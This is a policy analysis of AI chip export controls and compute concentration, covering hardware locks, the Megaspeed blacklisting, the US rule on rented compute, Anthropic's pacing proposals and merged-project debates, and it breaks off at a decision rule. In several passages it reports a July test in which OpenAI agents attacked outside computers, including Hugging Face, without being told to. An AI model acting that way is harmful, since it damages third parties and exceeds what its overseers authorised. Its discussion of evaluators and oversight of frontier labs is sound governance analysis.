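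Counting operations on the chip still needs research, and Ansari places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia's engineers designed them for debugging, and software can access them too easily. One proposal is to scatter 10,000 small locks over each chip. Each lock would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another is to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it would be easier to protect but would become a single point of failure.

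Time is a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the locks, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in early 2027, the locks would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chipmaking, which must be concentrated for anyone to impose such locks, may not stay concentrated much longer than that.

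Ansari does not expect locks to work perfectly against states. A more realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This works only if other states will act on what the inspectors find. If the US government opened the locks on its own chips, the Netherlands and South Korea would learn of it but would still need a way to respond.

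### How one state comes to direct a shared network

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how one country can turn a network that many countries share into a weapon. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

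Their leading example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. Its member banks own it, and it was supposed to be neutral. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records by subpoena from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in the United States. Europeans learned of this from the press in 2006. SWIFT later moved messages sent within Europe to a Swiss data centre, but in 2010 the European Union signed an agreement that let American access continue with some safeguards.

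Governments next used SWIFT to cut countries off. In 2012, members of the US Congress threatened to sanction SWIFT unless it expelled Iranian banks. The European Union then passed a measure requiring the expulsion, and SWIFT complied. Europe broadly agreed with American policy on Iran at the time.

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the European Union forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November. It described this as a step to protect the stability of the financial system, but it had also come under American pressure, and its member banks depended on access to the dollar. France, Germany and Britain set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

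The United States has the same two powers in the chip trade. Its rules require suppliers to find out who uses their chips and report some of what they learn, so officials can watch the network, and licensing lets them cut buyers off from it. TSMC depends on American tools, which gives Washington a hold over the company much like the one it had over SWIFT's members because they depended on the dollar. In 2020 the United States extended its export law to chips made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although neither company was American.

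The comparison with SWIFT is weaker in two respects. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service at once, while a data centre keeps the chips it has. Excluded countries can also build replacements, at least for older technology. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) describes guidance from Beijing requiring new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders. A large buyer that expects to be cut off can therefore stop buying American chips first, and each Chinese chip it buys instead reduces the leverage the United States gets from controlling exports.

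### Refusals and delays

Allies have sometimes resisted American export controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American firms and licensees of American designs, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser, an American firm, to deliver its compressors. Washington lifted the sanctions that November. The Europeans had strong commercial reasons to refuse, and they did so together.

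Delay has been more common in the chip trade. After American officials pressed it to withhold the licence, the Dutch government never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. But when the United States restricted older chipmaking tools in October 2022, Japan's rules did not take effect until July 2023 and the Dutch ones until that September. ASML could ship some of the affected machines until the end of the year, and Chinese companies stocked up during the delay.

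The allies' independent licensing offices can produce rules that differ from the American ones, and the differences can influence Washington. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the United States tightened its own equipment rules in October 2023, apparently to match what Japan and the Netherlands had done. But the allies used their independence to slow or adjust restrictions on China. None of them has withheld chipmaking equipment or chips to slow an American developer, which the argument about a decisive lead would require them to do.

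Companies usually adapt when a government refuses to let them sell. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. When the White House refused to allow another of these chips, the B30A, in late 2025, Nvidia worked on changing the design in the hope that officials would reconsider, according to Reuters, citing The Information. This is ordinary commercial behaviour, but it is not what an independent gatekeeper would do. Nvidia does sometimes refuse customers, in one case well before the government acted.

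### The Megaspeed case

American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department has not charged it. The article also cites trade records showing that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion in Nvidia equipment, much of which it rented to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Evidence that a company rents chips outside China to a Chinese customer does not prove that it smuggles chips into China.

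The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published the official timeline in a joint statement in mid-November. According to the summary in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

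Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, only on 23 November 2026, some 17 months after Nvidia's decision. A company's own list binds only that company, but the Entity List requires every supplier of American goods to get a licence to supply a listed buyer, which officials would normally refuse. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off adding several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

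The reason for the delay is disputed. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports both accounts. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments describe the transfer to Justice as the normal next step after an inspection. Prosecutors sometimes ask regulators to hold back to avoid warning a suspect, so a delay is weak evidence of improper influence. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia exerted improper influence.

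Other parts of the government wanted faster action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), he said that "Commerce has the pen". Formally, the Entity List works much like the majority rule above: a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies by majority vote. If Bessent's description is right, the department that prepares the paperwork can still delay a decision the others favour, which gives it something close to a veto over refusals.

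The Commerce Department posted its blacklisting of Megaspeed hours after Nvidia's board restored Jensen Huang as chief executive. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that President Trump had assured the board that Huang's return would not threaten national security. The president was helping to settle who would run Nvidia while his administration was deciding the company's export licences and investigating one of its customers. Nvidia and the US government can hardly count as separate checks under those conditions.

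The blacklisting covered six other companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* cites a report that Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which put up its entire business as security. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia's government responded by saying it would tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, although only two are Malaysian. Singapore continued its own investigation and, according to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*, said it had received limited help from the United States.

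### The rule on rented compute

The US government announced its rule on remote access to chips a week before the listing. BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd way for a department to describe its own regulation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported days earlier that Commerce was finishing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale sees BIS's wording as a sign of a split between agencies. Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that it shows the administration knows how little credibility Commerce has.

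The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of an official measure of processing performance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts this at roughly 800 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that serve only systems for recommending products or posts can avoid the requirement.

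Suppliers must also investigate their customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a foreign data centre cannot or will not say who uses its chips, the supplier must presume that the use breaks the rules. This single regulation gives the United States both of Farrell and Newman's powers, because the threat of refusal pushes data centres to disclose their users, and officials need that information to decide whom to refuse.

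A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send the bureau monthly reports. Google or Microsoft can therefore keep equipping data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The provision may help prevent smuggling, but it also moves more of the region's rental market towards companies that the US government can direct. Washington can also put pressure on the host countries, because a government that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions or a lower status under American export law.

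The rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so on McGuire's reading it does not cover data centres inside the United States. McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. The gap does not come from the exemption for American companies in the five countries, and those companies' data centres there must still follow the limits on serving Chinese customers.

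If Chinese developers move to Virginia, they will have compute but even less independence. American officials could inspect those data centres more easily and order the owners to cut off a customer without asking another country for help. The gap therefore gives China more power to act, but it also gives the United States more power to block.

Someone could challenge the rule in court. The bureau had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The bill passed the House but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A court could more readily hear a claim that the bureau exceeded its powers than a claim that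 it used them badly.

The rule is in force, and in early December law firms were advising clients on how to comply, as in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it applies while the bureau considers changes. The public can comment until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

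Politics may matter more than the comments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump left to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the day of the announcement. Gewirtz worried that Trump seemed unaware of the rule and would face people in China who wanted it gone. Washington has backed away from export controls before. The Biden administration published a much broader rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips in January 2025, but its successor never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November text. A different rule, which would extend the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more, is on hold until 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the trade truce between the United States and China runs out on the same day. Washington could trade away the rule on rented compute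 without any other gatekeeper's consent, just as it adopted it.

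## What chip controls do to the distribution of compute

A government with power over the chip trade can deny compute to particular buyers, usually foreign ones, or cap how much any developer may use. Nearly all American controls so far have been denials. Only a cap, which also applies to domestic companies, directly limits a front-runner at home.

The two affect concentration differently. Suppose an American leader has 60 units of compute, an American runner-up has 30, and a Chinese developer has 10.

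| Policy | American leader | American runner-up | Chinese developer | Leader's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 2.17 |
| Denial that halves Chinese compute | 60 | 30 | 5 | 63% | 1.99 |
| Cap of 40 units per developer | 40 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 2.46 |
| Everyone cut by half | 30 | 15 | 5 | 60% | 2.17 |

Denying chips to the leader's rivals increases the leader's share of compute, even if the leader gets no extra chips. A cap that affects only the leader narrows its lead. Halving everyone's compute may slow progress, but it doesn't change how concentrated compute is.

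Supporters of chip denial generally want the American share of compute to rise. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* pairs export controls with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships that widen the absolute gap in compute. Anthropic argues that the controls defend a lead that democracies shouldn't squander, which is a preference about who holds the lead. Denial can help keep power from concentrating only indirectly, for instance by making it safe for the leader to slow down.

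### Two American policies and their effect by 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would affect the gap between all the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms.

Under the transactional policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through US hyperscalers. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress clamp down on remote access and smuggling and roll back export licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the frontier. The Commerce Department made those licences possible in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense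 unless smuggling and unregulated remote access are stopped.

For two holders, one with r times as much compute as the other, the effective number is

N = (r + 1)² / (r² + 1).

Applied to Rhodium's gaps, the formula gives these results:

| Scenario | Chinese chip production | Gap | China's share of the two countries' compute | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | – | 7x | 12.5% | 1.28 |
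| Transactional, 2030 | Weak | 5x | 17% | 1.38 |
| Transactional, 2030 | Strong | 3x | 25% | 1.60 |
| 2027, before strict enforcement takes effect | – | 6x | 14% | 1.32 |
| Strict, 2027 | – | 12x | 8% | 1.17 |
| Strict, 2030 | Weak | 17x | 6% | 1.12 |
| Strict, 2030 | Strong | 5x | 17% | 1.38 |

Each step towards strict enforcement concentrates compute further, but the effective number barely reflects China's loss. If the American total stays the same, a gap that doubles from 6x to 12x leaves Chinese developers with half as much compute.

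Compute in the transactional scenario would also be less dispersed than it looks, because Chinese companies would rent part of theirs from American hyperscalers, and Washington can order the hyperscalers to stop. If the gap were 3x and half of China's compute came from these rentals, one order would raise the gap to 6x. Rented chips located in the United States would also seem to count on both sides of Rhodium's ratio, as part of the American installed base and as compute available to Chinese firms.

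Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between these two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing fully to either.

### How many chips China can make

Under strict enforcement, China would have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 with strong chip production as with weak production, assuming the same American total. Current output suggests that production is starting out weak. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated what Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could achieve on very generous assumptions: 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its share would fall because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

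An IFP estimate for 2026, cited by the Hudson Institute, is lower. It puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Rhodium finds much smaller gaps because it counts everything Chinese firms can use, including chips bought in earlier years and capacity rented abroad.

The obstacle is manufacturing as well as design. According to the Asia Society, chips from the most advanced process at SMIC, China's main foundry, cost an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalents. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. At that yield, SMIC would need about three times as many silicon wafers, and the machine time to process them, to make the same number of working chips.

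Critics of the controls reply that scarcity drives Chinese firms to solve these problems. The Cipher Brief argues that the restrictions bought time but also created a parallel Chinese industry beyond Western influence. The Asia Society objects that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, and that the controls forced Chinese companies onto inferior hardware at a critical moment. Both can be partly right. Beijing wanted its own chips regardless of the controls, but a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to settle for Huawei's.

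Some American policymakers favour limited sales of better chips to China, so that Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. The Institute for Progress warns that Beijing may be restricting American chips only to win better ones in negotiations, in which case selling them would give up the main American advantage.

By Rhodium's figures, if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to be strong instead of weak, the gap in 2030 would be 5x, the same as under the transactional policy with weak production. The United States would have gained no relative compute by then and would have lost leverage over Chinese developers. The case for strict enforcement would then rest on the wider gap in the years before 2030.

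### The effect on other countries

Chip controls aimed at China also restrict other countries. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips bound for five countries because those countries might pass the chips on. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha, who considers India to be in third place, writes that every tool for slowing China also slows a country in that position.

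Denying chips to smaller countries affects concentration about as much as denying them to China. If the United States has 72% of new compute, China has 10%, and the remaining 18% is scattered among small holders, the effective number of holders is 1.89. If controls deprive China of five percentage points and nobody else receives those chips, the number falls to 1.73. If smaller countries lose the five points instead, it falls to 1.71. In both cases the American share of what remains rises to 76%. If the withheld chips go to American data centres, concentration rises further.

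Smaller countries also have little say in the rules. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that they could lose influence over AI governance if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race between themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would give them a clearer route to chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. A published standard would be more predictable than a licensing officer's judgement. But the agreement would still divide the world into states that make the chips and states that must qualify for them, and a chipmaking state that broke the rules would be hard to cut off because it has its own factories.

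### A lead as permission to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the main indirect argument for denial in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cites a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked outside computers without being told to. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace, but not to stop training models. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

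*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains the argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any more. Amodei therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (Sputnik, 2026).

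ChinaTalk's slowdown analysis uses a rule that each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three months of lead. By that rule, the doubling in Rhodium's strict scenario for 2027 would let American developers delay about three months longer before China caught up. That would help safety testing, but it is much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes a slowdown could provide.

China might respond to a widening gap. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing could act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage. Sinha describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, and the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more,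 not when it has fewer chips. This suggests that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing may do more to bring about a joint slowdown than further export controls would. But a two-player model can't settle that, because it leaves out the race among American companies.

Denying China chips could still help as a bargaining tool. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both sides. But the threat can only win concessions if the United States is willing not to carry it out when China agrees. Controls meant to make the American lead permanent offer Beijing nothing in return for slowing down.

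### Whether anything makes the leader slow down

A lead over China allows American developers to slow down, but they could instead use the same three months to get further ahead. A government that justifies its controls by the need to win may also find it harder to ask its own companies to wait. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly argues that a merged American project, even with a larger lead, might be less likely to pause at the crucial time if beating China was the reason for creating it.

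An American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Export controls widen the lead over China but do nothing about the gaps between American companies. A company that slowed down for safety until it had used up its lead over China could therefore lose its customers to another American company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem in its title. Each laboratory might accept a slowdown that bound everyone, but each has reason to keep going if the others might.

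Anthropic's unilateral steps are limited, and it can reverse them whenever it chooses. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models, and barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. These steps delayed Anthropic relative to Google, which meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

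Amodei agrees that voluntary steps aren't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model could help develop the next one. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to set it at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

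This would limit the domestic leader without taking away any of its chips, but whether its lead shrank would depend on the timing and design. A lead of a few months is worth more when software improves faster, so a speed limit imposed before the acceleration would keep the gap small. If the limit came when the leader was eight times ahead, and slowed everyone's doubling time from one month to three, the follower would need nine months instead of three to reach the leader's current level. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids this problem because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Congress would need to keep that feature, which would let followers put a new model to work on research at once and catch up while the leader waited.

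It would also need some way to check compliance. Sinha points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. A cap on chips would be easier to verify, but a fixed cap would constrain the leader less as its software improved. Inspectors with access to a company's research could see those improvements, which is why Amodei emphasises embedded evaluators.

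Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them in banks and large fines may follow. Karpf expects that an evaluator working at Anthropic for a fraction of the usual salary would soon apply for a job there, and compares the likely result with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic. But he reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would decide whether a risk report was good enough, since without an answer a company could file the report and continue as before.

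The US government can use export controls, which were designed to deny technology to other countries, to stop a leading company at home. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But Fortune describes the administration's decisions in that period as having few rules and little transparency. If officials can restrain one company and not another, they may change which laboratory leads without making the field more equal.

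President Trump has shown no wish to use this power for a general slowdown. He called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei's plan needs the US government both to deny chips to China and to restrain American companies. By early December 2026, it had tightened the controls on China, but the limits on American laboratories remained largely voluntary. Until that changes, denying chips to China widens the American lead, and the promised benefit depends on the goodwill of whoever is ahead.

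### The charge that pacing creates a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would give Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit output or keep prices up. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can hold certain conversations about safety. The article compares his plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let American industries coordinate under government supervision. It also cites railway companies that lobbied for published rates because these exposed any member who secretly undercut the others. Evaluators inside every laboratory could likewise show each company whether its rivals were keeping to the agreed pace.

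The companies would also have a financial motive. Training each new model is very expensive, and a common speed limit would let them all spend less without fearing that a rival would overtake them. This motive fits OpenAI, whose losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, better than Anthropic, which Karpf says has had two profitable quarters in a row. But Karpf also says Anthropic is ahead, and a slower race would help it stay there.

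Critics also fear that the incumbents would write the rules. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam told Freedom Bunker's readers, in effect, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and run it for their own benefit. Sinha writes that requiring a certificate for models with a certain capability freezes the ranking of companies on the day the rule takes effect.

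Restricting open models could harm the victims of cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, the company used the open model GLM to analyse the breach. Claude had been unable to help because of its safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The American Conservative. A rule that left only a few commercial models with similar safeguards would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used.

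These charges are serious, but some of the replies are strong. The agents in July attacked outsiders, not OpenAI's customers, so customers switching to competitors doesn't make OpenAI pay for the damage. Courts can order compensation only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. This is the ordinary economic case for regulation, and it would hold even if Amodei's motives were purely commercial.

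The industry has also been divided. Sinha reports that an earlier proposal for a self-regulatory body failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI told the president by phone that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. A cartel is hard to run when large producers lobby against it, though Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, later endorsed Amodei's essay. Sinha also doubts that Anthropic has captured the government, because the defence department blacklisted the company in March. The blacklisting is weaker evidence, since a company can have influence in one department even if another opposes it.

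Newcomers might escape most of the burden if the rules applied only above a high threshold of training compute. Belfield expects regulation of this kind to affect only five to ten of the world's largest companies, and argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does. A start-up would pay nothing until it was rich enough to cross the threshold, and by then it could afford an audit. But if the threshold stayed fixed while chips got cheaper, it would gradually cover smaller firms, and a start-up that meant to grow would have to plan for the rules long before they applied.

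Amodei answers part of the charge in his November essay. As thezvi quotes it, he opposes letting federal law override stricter state laws, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. An industry seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points, but neither position helps a new competitor.

The cartel charge is strongest against companies that use an antitrust exemption to agree on a common pace among themselves. Anyone with a cheaper or faster method would threaten that agreement. The charge is much weaker against a public cap that only the largest developer reaches. In the example with 60, 30 and 10 units, such a cap raised the effective number of developers from 2.17 to 2.46. A limit that lets everyone grow by the same percentage leaves that number unchanged and keeps the developers in the same order. A government-employed evaluator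 would also answer more of Karpf's objection than one under contract to a company. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, so Accenture has a good deal to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

### Combining the laboratories

A government could end the race between American companies by merging their frontier work. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training runs together. It would start with a pilot, grow as results justified more investment, take in the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give companies and allied states a reason to join.

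The proposal depends on training continuing to get more expensive. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the largest companies and richest states could afford. Belfield therefore sees the choice as between a joint project and megaprojects run by a technology giant or a single state, and he thinks a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening to others. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or if better algorithms and distributed training let smaller groups compete.

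The merger would greatly increase concentration by this measure. If four equal developers became one, the effective number would fall from 4 to 1. The allies in the partnership would count as separate holders if they shared control of the project, for example if each could veto a training run or suspend the use of a model. If they only contributed money and chips while Washington gave the orders, Washington would be the sole holder.

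Forethought, a research organisation, concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival laboratory would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the US government than any one of several laboratories could be, since there is only one president to work with. All three conditions would help a small group that wanted to seize power.

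The expected benefits are less certain. A single project would end racing between American companies, but regulation could also reduce it, and competition sometimes pushes companies to improve safety. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China, unless China merged its own laboratories in response or bureaucracy slowed the American project. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more attractive target. Forethought presents this analysis as a rough research note and lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, China may lack the chips to respond, or securing several laboratories against theft may be impossible.

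Forethought also suggests rules that would limit a leading laboratory without merging it with the others. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its models. The government could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that it couldn't keep their capabilities to itself. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth or less of its best model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency.

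This last rule is attractive during rapid progress because it limits the gap in capability, which a limit on months would not do. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, the models that rivals can buy are at most a year behind. If growth speeds up to tenfold a month, they are at most a month behind. But these sales would spread dangerous capabilities faster and give thieves more copies to steal. Rivals would also need enough chips to run the models they bought.

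Forethought describes a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve competition among sellers, but the project could stop sharing whenever its managers or the government chose. Forethought considers several independent laboratories a sturdier protection because they don't need anyone's permission to remain competitors.

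### Fewer and larger data centres

Controls are easier to enforce when chips are in a few large, known places. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, record each change of owner and let inspectors audit chips at random. Frontier training would take place at facilities with extensive security. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A late reply might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

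Random audits need surprisingly few checks. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. An inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Checking 300 randomly chosen chips takes a single visit if all the chips are in one building. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 offices, the same checks mean travelling to about 260 of them. Keeping the chips in one place saves more work with each additional country whose permission the inspectors would otherwise need. The sample is reliable only if the owner can't move chips around during the visit or show the inspectors a fake, so each chip's identity has to be hard to copy.

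Chips can be housed together without belonging to one owner. Twenty companies could each own chips in the same three data centres and rent only the floor space, power and cooling. Ownership would be as dispersed as before, and inspectors would have only three places to visit. In practice, a university or small firm that now keeps its own machines would probably rent computing power from a hyperscaler instead, because hyperscalers already run the large sites. The power to block access would then shift to the hyperscalers, even if the same people kept using the compute.

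A data centre's operator can also cut its power, and so can the host country's government. A few very large sites are tempting targets for sabotage, and Forethought's warning about a merged project applies to them, since security becomes harder again when a site has many more staff and entrances. Spreading the sites over several allied countries would keep inspections manageable and prevent any single host from switching them all off. This would mean building more of the largest data centres outside the United States, but American rules on exports and rented compute have mostly discouraged this.

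## Weighing the two options with numbers

Compute controls might keep one actor from gaining a decisive lead, but they also create power that someone can abuse. A simple calculation can compare these two risks. Its inputs are uncertain, and some are little more than guesses, but it shows how much a guess would have to change to alter which option looks better.

### The decision rule

The calculation has five inputs:

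- q₀ is the chance that one actor gains a decisive lead without gates.
- q₁ is the chance that one actor gains it with gates.
- L is the harm if that happens.
- g is the chance that someone captures or abuses the power of the gates.
- h is the harm from that capture or abuse.

The expected harm from concentrated power is q₀·L without gates and q₁·L + g·h with them. Gates are therefore the less concentrating option when

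(q₀ − q₁)·L > g·h.

Dividing by h shows that gates are the better option if g is below (q₀ − q₁)·L/h. L and h matter only through their ratio, so nobody has to decide how bad either outcome is in lives or money.

The term g·h covers only the power added by controls. The discretion that Nvidia and the hyperscalers already have over their customers cancels out because it exists with or without controls.

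### Three illustrative cases

Let L be 100 and h be 30, so a decisive lead does a little over three times as much harm as abuse of the gates. These values and the probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates.

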